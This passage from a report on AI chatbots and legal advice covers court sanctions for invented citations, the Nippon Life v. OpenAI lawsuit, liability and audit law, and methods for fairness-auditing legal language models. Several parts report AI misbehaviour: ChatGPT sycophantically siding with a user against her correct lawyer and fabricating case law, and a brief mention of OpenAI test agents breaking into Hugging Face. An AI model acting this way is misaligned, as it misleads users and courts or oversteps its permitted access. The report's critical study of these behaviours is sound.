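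The rates also don't show the growth in numbers. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If AI helped some of those people to sue, they may have gained something even though the average case did no better. The poorest may have gained least. Self-represented plaintiffs who qualified for a court fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% of the total, and Cohen-Sasson found no clear link between a waiver and AI text.

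The additional cases also make work for others. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and hearings) per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy call this a burden on the courts, and Georgetown Law objects that this description blames people who have no other help. Lawyers also added to the workload, since entries per case rose by 23% in cases with lawyers and 38% in cases without them.

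### Penalties for invented citations

In 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. A federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The judge also found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made misleading statements to the court.

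Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since built a database of such decisions from around the world. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. Errors may have fallen less than the case count if courts now find them too routine to discuss. The fall is also weak evidence about how often filings cite real cases for things they don't support, which is harder to notice.

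Charlotin includes warnings in the database, so an entry is not necessarily a punishment. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted fines in 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025 and in 58 of the 668 from 2026 up to late July.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 885 American entries for self-represented people and 587 for lawyers. These counts can't be used to compare the two groups' error rates per filing, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK by the same month.

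Lawyers face heavier consequences because they have professional duties and can lose their licences. Of the 587 lawyer entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with some recording both. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These sums include payments towards the opponent's legal costs.

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer's brief to the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, contained several invented citations. The lawyer was evasive when the court asked about them, and in February 2026 the court imposed a $2,500 penalty, according to *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026). The judges wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

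A lawyer's mistake can also hurt clients. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from an insurance dispute in Massachusetts after finding fictitious citations in three filings. The clients lost the lawyer they had chosen, and the attorney had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. But Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file false citations still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

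Courts tend to be more lenient with self-represented people than with lawyers. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, sued a school district, claiming it had removed him for complaining about the treatment of female athletes. He used AI to write a motion that accused the district's lawyers of making false claims, but the motion cited cases that did not exist. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that the district asked for $7,000, but in March 2026 the judge fined him $500 and warned of a harsher penalty next time. Brownfield had already spent $1,800 on a course about AI errors and ethics. His underlying claim survived, and he was preparing for trial.

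People who consult a chatbot about a case may also have to show their opponent the conversation. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant could not keep his exchanges with Claude about his defence private, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. That same month, a Michigan judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT records because the judge considered them part of her preparation for the case. People who tell a chatbot about the weak points in their story, as a good adviser would want them to, cannot yet be sure whether a court will let them keep the conversation private.

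### Harms that leave no court record

A mistake enters Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, only if someone files a document containing it, someone notices it and a judge writes about it. Charlotin states that the database does not cover all false citations. It was never meant to cover bad advice that people follow outside court.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells three tenants that they have weak claims to get their deposits back. One gives up, another waits until the time limit for suing has passed, and the third accepts $300 from a landlord who owes $1,200. None of them files a claim, so no court has a record of their losses. If the second tenant did sue, the court file would show that the claim was too late, but probably not that the chatbot contributed to the delay.

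Even when a case reaches court, the record may not show the harm. Shah and Levy's data count a settlement the same way whether the plaintiff got all of what was due or a tenth of it. Some of the additional settlements could therefore be bad deals that people accepted on a chatbot's advice.

Court records miss benefits too. They do not show that the landlord in the Reddit posts waived a fee after receiving a formal letter, or that someone avoided a hopeless lawsuit because a chatbot correctly advised against it. Researchers have not measured how common any of these outcomes are, so the harms that courts see could be a small or a large part of the total.

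Unfair answers are especially likely to stay hidden if they discourage people from suing. Suppose 100 tenants like Claire and 100 like Fatima all have good claims. A chatbot wrongly talks 5 of the first group and 25 of the second out of suing, and everyone else sues and wins. Court records would show 95 wins for the first group, 75 for the second, and no losses for either. The 20 additional people in the second group who lost their money would look the same in those records as people who never had a dispute.

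## Who is answerable under present law, and does any law require an audit?

A tenant who loses money through bad legal advice can recover it only if the adviser owed her a duty to get the advice right. Lawyers owe their clients that duty whether or not they use AI. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's maker owes users a similar duty, and a user's opponent, rather than a user, brought the best-known lawsuit on the subject. None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a fairness test of the legal answers that chatbots give the public.

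### Lawyers are responsible for what they use

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of American lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that the ABA expects lawyers to understand the benefits and risks of AI tools, protect confidential information and carefully review the output before relying on it. How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent prompting the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours it saved.

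*ABA weighs in on generative AI use in legal practice*, by the law firm Katten, notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding. Each state sets the binding rules, which already required lawyers to be competent, be honest with the court and supervise their assistants, so the ABA's opinion on generative AI mostly applies existing duties to a new tool.

A state can discipline a lawyer who breaks these rules, but to be compensated, the client normally has to sue for malpractice and show that the lawyer's carelessness caused a loss. Suppose Claire's lawyer relies on an AI draft that leaves out the double claim, and Claire recovers $1,200 instead of $2,400. She would have to prove that a careful lawyer would have found the claim and that she would have won it. The $1,200 she lost is less than most lawyers would charge to bring the case, so the right to sue is worth more in large disputes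 than in small ones.

England has similar rules. The leading decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases of false citations. Lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers research by other people. In one of the cases, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI tools.

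The judges also told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers comply. They quoted a warning from the Bar Council, which represents barristers, that careless use of AI can lead to negligence claims.

England may add little to these duties. The Civil Justice Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) considers whether lawyers need new rules. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Council's working group suggested that existing duties may be enough for written arguments and statements of case. The final report was due later in 2026, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026). The project covers only legal representatives, not people who draft their own papers.

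In the European Union, lawyers' duties come from national law and national bars. In October 2025, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe published a guide that applies familiar duties, such as competence and confidentiality, to the use of generative AI.

The duty to check protects clients from unfair answers only indirectly. A lawyer can compare a draft with the statute but can't see what the tool would have written for a different client. The Bar Council warns in its guidance that bias in these systems "may be invisible". Only a lawyer who researches the deposit law independently will catch an omission such as the missing double claim.

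### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

When people use a chatbot without a lawyer, no professional has to check the answer. In March 2026, Nippon Life, an American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, filed a lawsuit in federal court in Chicago that tests whether the chatbot's maker can be liable instead. The account below follows the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), most of which no court has yet tested.

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which had disability insurance for its employees through Nippon Life. The insurer began paying her benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and stopped in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled. She sued, and on January 2, 2024, she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all claims related to the policy. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means she could not bring it again.

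A year later, she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and that she wanted to reopen the case. He replied that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT answered that he was.

Dela Torre fired her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. She argued, among other things, that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. In February 2025 the judge refused, ruling that the settlement was valid and that her "second thoughts" were no reason to undo it.

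By then she had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon Life to it. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, counts over 60 filings in total. The complaint lists more, with 30 in the first case after the motion to reopen and 57 in the second, counting documents that appear on two lists only once. One filing cited a decision that does not exist at the reference given. When asked about it, ChatGPT summarized the same nonexistent decision.

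The gaslighting exchange looks like sycophancy, since Dela Torre asked a leading question and ChatGPT sided with her against a lawyer who was right. But the complaint paraphrases the exchange, so it's unclear how she described the situation or whether ChatGPT added any warnings.

Nippon Life makes three claims, and in May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case.

| Claim | What the insurer has to show | OpenAI's main answer |
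|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. | ChatGPT predicts text and cannot know or intend anything. |
| Abuse of process | Dela Torre used court procedures for an improper purpose, and OpenAI helped her. | She was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool, and her own judge could deal with bad arguments. |
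| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence. | ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law. |

The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois and from giving Dela Torre any more legal help.

RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also called it a helpful research aid that improves access to justice. The two statements can both be true, although Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to benefit from contradictory claims. A book of legal forms, for example, helps people in court but has no legal knowledge or skill.

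Nippon Life's better reply is that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company can have knowledge and intentions even if its product has none. It argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because it monitors chats. This could be hard to prove, because software can scan millions of conversations for abuse without any employee learning about one woman's settlement.

The insurer has also cited OpenAI's description of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI called those agents "hyperfocused" on their goal. But they were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what ChatGPT intended, if anything, when it answered Dela Torre in January 2025.

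The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish's article appeared, and it reported no ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

### Why the opponent is suing and not the user

Dela Torre is not a party to the case against OpenAI. The chatbot's advice may have harmed her too, since it led her to fire lawyers who had advised her correctly and to spend months on a hopeless case. But to sue OpenAI for negligence, she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, that the advice fell below some standard and that she lost money as a result. She had also agreed to terms under which users should not treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon Life did not agree to those terms, and its legal bills are an obvious loss.

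A user's opponent has a reason to sue the company behind a chatbot when the chatbot encourages a weak claim, but not when it discourages a strong one. If a chatbot wrongly tells Fatima that she has no right to her deposit, her landlord keeps $1,200 and has no reason to sue. A company that feared lawsuits only from opponents could protect itself by making its chatbot more discouraging, which would hurt people with good claims.

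The order Nippon Life wants would not help users much either, because people in Illinois could lose legal help from ChatGPT without getting anything better. The case also does not raise the question of whether ChatGPT would have answered another user differently.

The insurer's lawsuit may not settle whether a chatbot can practise law. The National Law Review points out that the abuse of process claim does not depend on that question, so the insurer could win without the court answering it.

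Users in Europe have no clear route to compensation. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. But it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, so a tenant who lost only money because of a wrong deadline could not use it. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025. In the UK, a group of legal experts has consulted on a draft statement about how existing law applies to harm from AI. *Lawyers using AI* (Pratt, 2026) discusses the draft.

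The Federal Trade Commission has applied American consumer protection law to one legal chatbot. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. Under an order made final in 2025, the company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed as well as a lawyer. The need for evidence came from the advertising, so a company that never compares its chatbot to a lawyer would not need a test to support the comparison.

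### Who may give legal advice

In the mid-1800s, some American states let almost anyone practise law. According to Kalish, Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave the right to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and its Supreme Court said in 1841 that licensing lawyers protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

Illinois courts still define the practice of law broadly, to include drafting court papers for someone else and, in general, all advice to clients about the law. People may represent themselves, but a friend without a licence may not do for Dela Torre what ChatGPT allegedly did. The main difficulty, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, is that the law Nippon Life relies on refers to a "person". Illinois also has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers it the obvious fit, but Nippon Life did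 not include it in its complaint.

Publishers of legal self-help books have faced similar accusations. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of a book on avoiding probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate, even though the book came with forms and instructions. Unlike a book, a chatbot applies the law to the facts each user describes, which makes it more useful and more like a lawyer.

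In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms, was practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature changed the definition of practising law, and legal software is now exempt if it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption requires no evidence that the software is accurate or fair.

Recent proposals go in both directions:

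- **Tighter rules:** A New York bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.
- **A safe harbour:** Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Pierga quotes, expects the Nippon Life case to push courts and regulators to define which legal uses of AI are allowed. Kahana thinks that ChatGPT crossed the line in this case because OpenAI had not built it to refuse.
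- **Protection for developers:** The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from June 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over tools used by lawyers and other professionals, if the developers publish certain information about their models. The professionals would stay responsible for their own work.

The New York bill would do the most for someone like Fatima, because it would let her sue the company herself. But she would first have to discover that the advice was wrong.

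### What the companies' terms say

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?* quotes a view that the change could help Nippon Life, because it suggests OpenAI knew of the problem and could have acted earlier. But the rule was not entirely new, since OpenAI had similar wording in its policies from 2023 and later kept it for businesses that built products on its models.

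It's also unclear how the rule applies to a tenant who asks about her own deposit. She is not giving advice to anyone, and tests by Escher and colleagues suggest that the chatbot will often answer her. OpenAI could enforce its terms strictly by training the model to refuse, but many people who can't afford a lawyer would then lose the help.

Under Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, a business that uses Anthropic's models to give consumers legal guidance must have a qualified professional review the output and must disclose that it uses AI. These requirements do not apply when someone asks Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, directly.

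Neither company's rule requires anyone to test whether different users get equally good answers. Both rules are also terms of private contracts, which the companies can change and outsiders usually can't enforce.

### What European law requires

Discrimination law can prohibit unfair answers without requiring anyone to look for them. In Britain, for instance, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits businesses from discriminating by race or sex when they serve the public, but it places no general duty on private companies to test their services. A user who wanted to sue would need evidence that other people got better answers, and users rarely have this.

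The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its category for justice covers AI that helps judicial authorities research facts and law or apply the law to a case, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A chatbot that advises a tenant and a research tool for the tenant's lawyer both fall outside this category. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) cites the Act as a law that requires fairness audits of high-stakes systems, but that description is too broad for legal advice.

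Even for AI used by courts, the Act does not require an independent fairness audit. The developer has to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, manage risks and keep records that regulators can inspect, but it can assess its own compliance.

These duties do not apply until December 2, 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

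The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, including the ones behind the main chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for "systemic" risks. The EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply, requires every such developer to consider four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code also mentions risks to fundamental rights as something to consider, but it has no test of whether legal answers are fair.

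### What American states require

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The duty starts in 2028, but it appears to cover only severe safety risks. The law resembles one in California, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a chatbot that told thousands of tenants the wrong deadline would fall far short of that. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's safety work without checking the legal advice its models give.

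Colorado came closer to covering legal help. Its AI law, as passed in 2024, requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in "consequential decisions", which include decisions about whether someone gets a legal service, and at what cost or on what terms. Companies that use AI for these decisions must also assess its impact every year. The law would apply to a legal aid office that used AI to choose which callers get a lawyer, but probably not to a chatbot that gave a caller an incomplete answer about a deposit.

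The 2024 text also exempts chatbots that answer questions if their terms prohibit discriminatory or harmful content and they do not play a substantial part in a consequential decision. Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025 and has continued to reconsider it, so companies may never have to follow it in this form. In March 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill with a similar list that included legal services.

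### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

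Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. But the law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer broke the law, had no such tool or had decided its tool was exempt.

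The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. A rejected applicant, like a tenant with an incomplete answer, rarely knows how the software treated other people. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

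## How can a legal language model be audited for fairness?

A legal chatbot doesn't select people the way hiring software does, so its auditor first has to define what makes an answer worse, and then find out whether some people get worse answers more often for no legal reason. Much of the method comes from tests of models in other roles, such as sentencing criminals and assessing patients.

### The steps of an audit

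Suppose a tenants' charity wants to know whether a chatbot gives people like Fatima worse advice about deposits than people like Claire. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the task and the users. The charity picks deposit disputes and tests the free version of the chatbot, because its clients use that one.
2. State what should affect the answer and what should not. The state and the move-out date should. The tenant's name and earlier chats should not.
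3. Write realistic prompts. Real tenants misspell words and forget dates, so the charity starts from questions its clients have sent.
4. Vary one detail at a time. Two versions of a prompt differ only in the name, and several names stand for each group.
5. Run each version many times, and also re-run some prompts with nothing changed.
6. Score the answers against a checklist that lawyers wrote beforehand.
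7. Test whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce, allowing for the number of comparisons.
8. Publish the prompts, the version tested, the gaps and the smallest gap the audit could have detected.
9. Repeat the test whenever the company updates the chatbot.

An auditor needs legal knowledge to decide which details should not affect the answer. Nationality is irrelevant to a dispute over a deposit but can decide an immigration case. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for an automated audit in which one model rewrites a user's conversation and a fresh copy of the tested model answers the new version. The rewriter must keep identity details that directly affect matters such as legal rights, and remove those that are "merely demographic". *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of open-ended advice, varied the user's age, gender and birthplace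 (inside or outside the United States). A legal auditor could not copy that design for questions about visas or pensions, where the right answer can depend on birthplace or age.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a medical audit from November 2026, is a good model for the statistical steps. The researchers gave models the same pain cases with eight patient identities, covering four races and two sexes. They compared each patient with a White man on the same case and the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's chance choices. When they signalled identity by name on their own cases, they used two names per group, so that a reaction to one name was less likely to be mistaken for a reaction to the group.

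Re-running unchanged prompts shows how much of the difference between answers is noise. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical AI agent changed its decision in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. If a chatbot changes its deposit advice in 9% of identical re-runs and in 10% of pairs with different names, the names account for very little of the variation.

In the larger of the two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe opioids, so the researchers reported only that they had detected no difference, not that none existed. If an auditor reports "no bias found" without stating how large a gap the audit could have missed, the auditor may have asked the model too few questions to detect bias.

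Responses varied far more between models than between patients. One configuration gave the White male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, while another did so in 93%. Some configurations were the same model with step-by-step reasoning turned on or off, although the software that ran the models also varied. An audit of one version of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about another version, even one with the same name.

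### JudiFair: an audit of models as judges

The most detailed legal example concerns sentencing. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built the JudiFair dataset from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They listed 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, with 161 values altogether, and wrote a version of every judgment for each value, or 177,100 versions in total.

Some attributes describe the defendant or victim, such as gender, ethnicity and wealth. Others describe the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out cases where an attribute might be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then told 16 models to act as a judge and return a sentence in a fixed format.

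They used three measures. Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes when an attribute does:

Inconsistency = Σ(wₗ × pₗ) ÷ Σwₗ

Here pₗ is the share of judgments in which changing attribute l altered the sentence, and wₗ is the number of usable cases for that attribute. If changing gender altered 10% of 1,000 sentences and changing wealth altered 30% of 500, inconsistency would be 16.7%.

Bias is a change in a consistent direction. The researchers estimated it for each attribute with a regression:

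ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ(αⱼ × Treatedⱼ) + Σ(βᵢ × IDᵢ) + ε

The sentence is in months, and the logarithm keeps a few very long sentences from dominating the result. Treatedⱼ is 1 if a version has value j, such as a female defendant, and 0 if not. IDᵢ is 1 for every version of judgment i, so βᵢ accounts for everything particular to that case. The constant γ is the baseline, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient αⱼ is the effect of value j. For Qwen2.5 72B, the coefficient for a female defendant was −0.045, which means a sentence about 4.4% shorter than a man's for the same crime.

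Imbalanced inaccuracy means that a model's errors are larger for one group than for another. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from bias with an invented case in which the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, but a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is biased, since it gives women twice as long. But it is wrong by 50 months for each group, so there is no imbalanced inaccuracy. If it predicted 140 months for men and 200 for women, the errors would be 10 and 50 months, and it would have both faults. To measure imbalanced inaccuracy, the researchers ran the same regression with the size of the error in place of the sentence.

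The 65 attributes have 161 values in total, and one value of each attribute serves as the reference, which leaves 96 comparisons per model. An effect counted as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, so about ten of the 96 would pass by chance alone. The table shows five of the 15 models tested at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

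| Model | Sentences that changed with an attribute | Values with significant bias, out of 96 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17.3% | 39 | 48 months |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13.4% | 30 | 56 months |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 55.1% | 22 | 46 months |
| Mistral Small 3 | 18.6% | 19 | 70 months |
| LFM 40B | 58.8% | 12 | 111 months |

Fourteen of the 15 models had more biased values than chance would explain. The exception, LFM 40B, had 12, and chance would produce at least that many about a quarter of the time. This calculation treats the 96 comparisons as independent even though some share a reference group, as several religions do, but that overlap could hardly explain a count of 39.

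Demographic attributes produced bias more often than other attributes, and newer or larger models were no less biased. Hu and colleagues write that the models generally treated women more leniently where gender mattered, but their coefficients are more mixed. Qwen2.5 72B gave women shorter sentences, while Gemini Flash 1.5 gave them sentences about 11% longer, so combining the two models' results would hide bias in both.

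The inconsistency figures need the most caution, because they include changes that would have happened anyway. Raising the temperature to 1, which adds randomness, increased inconsistency from 18.6% to 83.7% for Amazon's Nova Lite, even though the attributes had not become more important. Without identical re-runs for comparison, the figure at either setting combines the attribute's effect with random variation.

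### Do more accurate models show more bias?

Across the 15 models, those with smaller errors had more biased values. Hu and colleagues suggest that models become more accurate by learning the patterns in real judgments, including the courts' own biases.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The correlation between a model's average error and its number of biased values is −0.70, but it depends heavily on LFM 40B, which was the least accurate and least biased model. Without LFM 40B, the correlation weakens to about −0.42, which chance could easily produce with 14 models.

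Noise could also explain the result. Bias is harder to detect in a model that gives erratic sentences, so such a model will have fewer significant values even if its underlying bias is just as strong. The researchers found fewer biased values in more inconsistent models. The result is still a good reason to measure accuracy and fairness separately, but it doesn't show that making a model more accurate makes it less fair.

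### From sentencing to advice

Most of JudiFair's design would work for legal advice. An auditor can hold the facts of a dispute constant, change one attribute, compare the versions of each case and correct for the number of tests. The distinction between bias and imbalanced inaccuracy also applies. A chatbot might overstate Claire's chances in court by 20 percentage points and understate Fatima's by 20. It would be equally inaccurate for both, but only Fatima would be likely to give up a good claim.

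The findings themselves apply less well to legal advice. The models acted as judges under Chinese criminal law, most were small, and all are now old. The attributes tested belonged to people in the case, while an audit of legal advice mainly varies the attributes of the person asking.

An audit of legal advice would also need a different benchmark. JudiFair measures error against the sentence a real court imposed, although courts may be biased and no court sentenced the altered defendants. For advice, lawyers can instead write down what a correct answer must contain, but scoring written advice is much harder than calculating the difference in months between two sentences.

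### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a chatbot gives favourable answers to 50% of questions from one group and 45% from another. The number of answers needed per group to detect this is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.45, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers per group.

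An auditor needs about 380 answers per group to tell a rate of 50% from one of 40%, and halving the gap roughly quadruples that number. Detecting a gap of 0.66 points, the average that Neplenbroek and colleagues found on legal questions where groups got different answers, takes about 90,000 answers per group.

The 1,560 answers also have to be independent. An auditor could reach that number by asking 52 questions 30 times each, but the 30 answers to one question will resemble each other. If any two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the whole set provides only as much information as about 100 independent answers (1,560 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5)). Repeating a question helps to measure how a name affects the answers to that question, but an auditor needs more questions to learn about tenants' questions in general.

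Pairing reduces the number because it removes the differences between questions. The auditor asks every question once as Claire and once as Fatima, and looks only at the pairs in which the answers differ. If D is the share of pairs that differ and d is the gap between the groups, the number of pairs is:

n = 7.84 × (D − d²) ÷ d²

Suppose the answers differ in 10% of pairs, with Claire doing better in 7.5% and Fatima in 2.5%. The gap is still five points, but the audit now needs only about 306 pairs, each with a different question, or 612 answers instead of 3,120. If the two answers in each pair were unrelated, about half of the pairs would differ and pairing would not reduce the number of answers needed.

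Using the same random seed for both versions makes the answers in a pair more alike, but not every company lets users set one. OpenAI's interface offered no seed for GPT-5.2, so Tonneau and colleagues ran their evaluation once on that model and with three seeds on each of the other two.

### Pooling questions among auditors

A small legal aid office may not have 306 suitable questions, and it cannot share its clients' confidential questions with anyone else. Auditopus, a method by Biswas and colleagues, lets several auditors combine their results without sharing any questions. Each auditor queries the model and sends the others only four numbers: how many questions came from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a favourable answer. Everyone then adds up the counts and calculates the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable answers.

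Adding the auditors' counts works better than averaging their separate estimates of the gap. In a test with 20 auditors, the middle 90% of the estimates covered a range of 0.14 when the auditors held similar questions. When their questions were very different, that range was 1.81 out of a possible 2, and many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong. Adding their counts still gave the right answer.

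Pooling is vulnerable to auditors who secretly work for the company and make up numbers. With 20 honest auditors and a true gap of 0.23, two dishonest ones were enough to bring the estimate below 0.05, the threshold for calling the model fair.

Auditopus guards against this by working in rounds and comparing each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor's counts stay fairly steady because the questions come from the same set every time, while a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting the counts to cancel out what the others report. New counts that are S standard deviations away from the auditor's past pattern get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + S)². Counts one standard deviation off therefore keep a quarter of their weight, and counts eight off keep about 1%.

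In tests on one of two datasets, this cut the share of attacks that made an unfair model look fair from 97% to 3%. It worked least well on models that were only slightly unfair. That is a concern for legal advice, where most measured gaps have been small. Someone who reported the same false rates every round might also go undetected.

Biswas and colleagues tested the method on spotting toxic comments and predicting occupations, but not on legal questions. Their measure also compares groups without holding the facts constant. If one group of tenants had weaker claims, a correct chatbot would give them fewer favourable answers and appear unfair. Legal aid offices could avoid this by using matched pairs and pooling the results. Ten offices with 31 pairs each would have 310, enough to meet the 306 they need.

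### Grading open-ended advice

Yes/no answers are easy to score, but people want explanations, and an auditor has to grade hundreds of them. Having lawyers read them all is expensive, so many researchers use another language model to grade them. The 2024 Challenge of AI in Law, a Chinese competition, did this in its legal consultation track, according to the survey of legal evaluations by Hu and colleagues.

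The marks from the Polish tribunal exam show how badly a language model can grade legal work. Karp and colleagues gave their model grader, GPT-4o, the examiners' criteria and a correct legal analysis to compare the judgments with. Marks are out of 100 unless another scale is given in the table.

| Judgment written by | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark | Examiners, use of legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (out of 30) |
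|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. The examiners' and GPT-4o's marks were closest on style and language, which counted for ten points. They differed most on legal provisions, where the examiners found irrelevant and nonexistent articles but GPT-4o found little wrong. The judgments looked professional even to the examiners, who noticed the flaws only on closer reading.

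For a fairness audit, the similarity of GPT-4o's marks is a bigger problem than their leniency. The examiners scored GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a small Polish model, 29 points apart, but GPT-4o scored them only 3 points apart. If a chatbot's answers to one group were that much worse than its answers to another, GPT-4o would have missed most of the difference.

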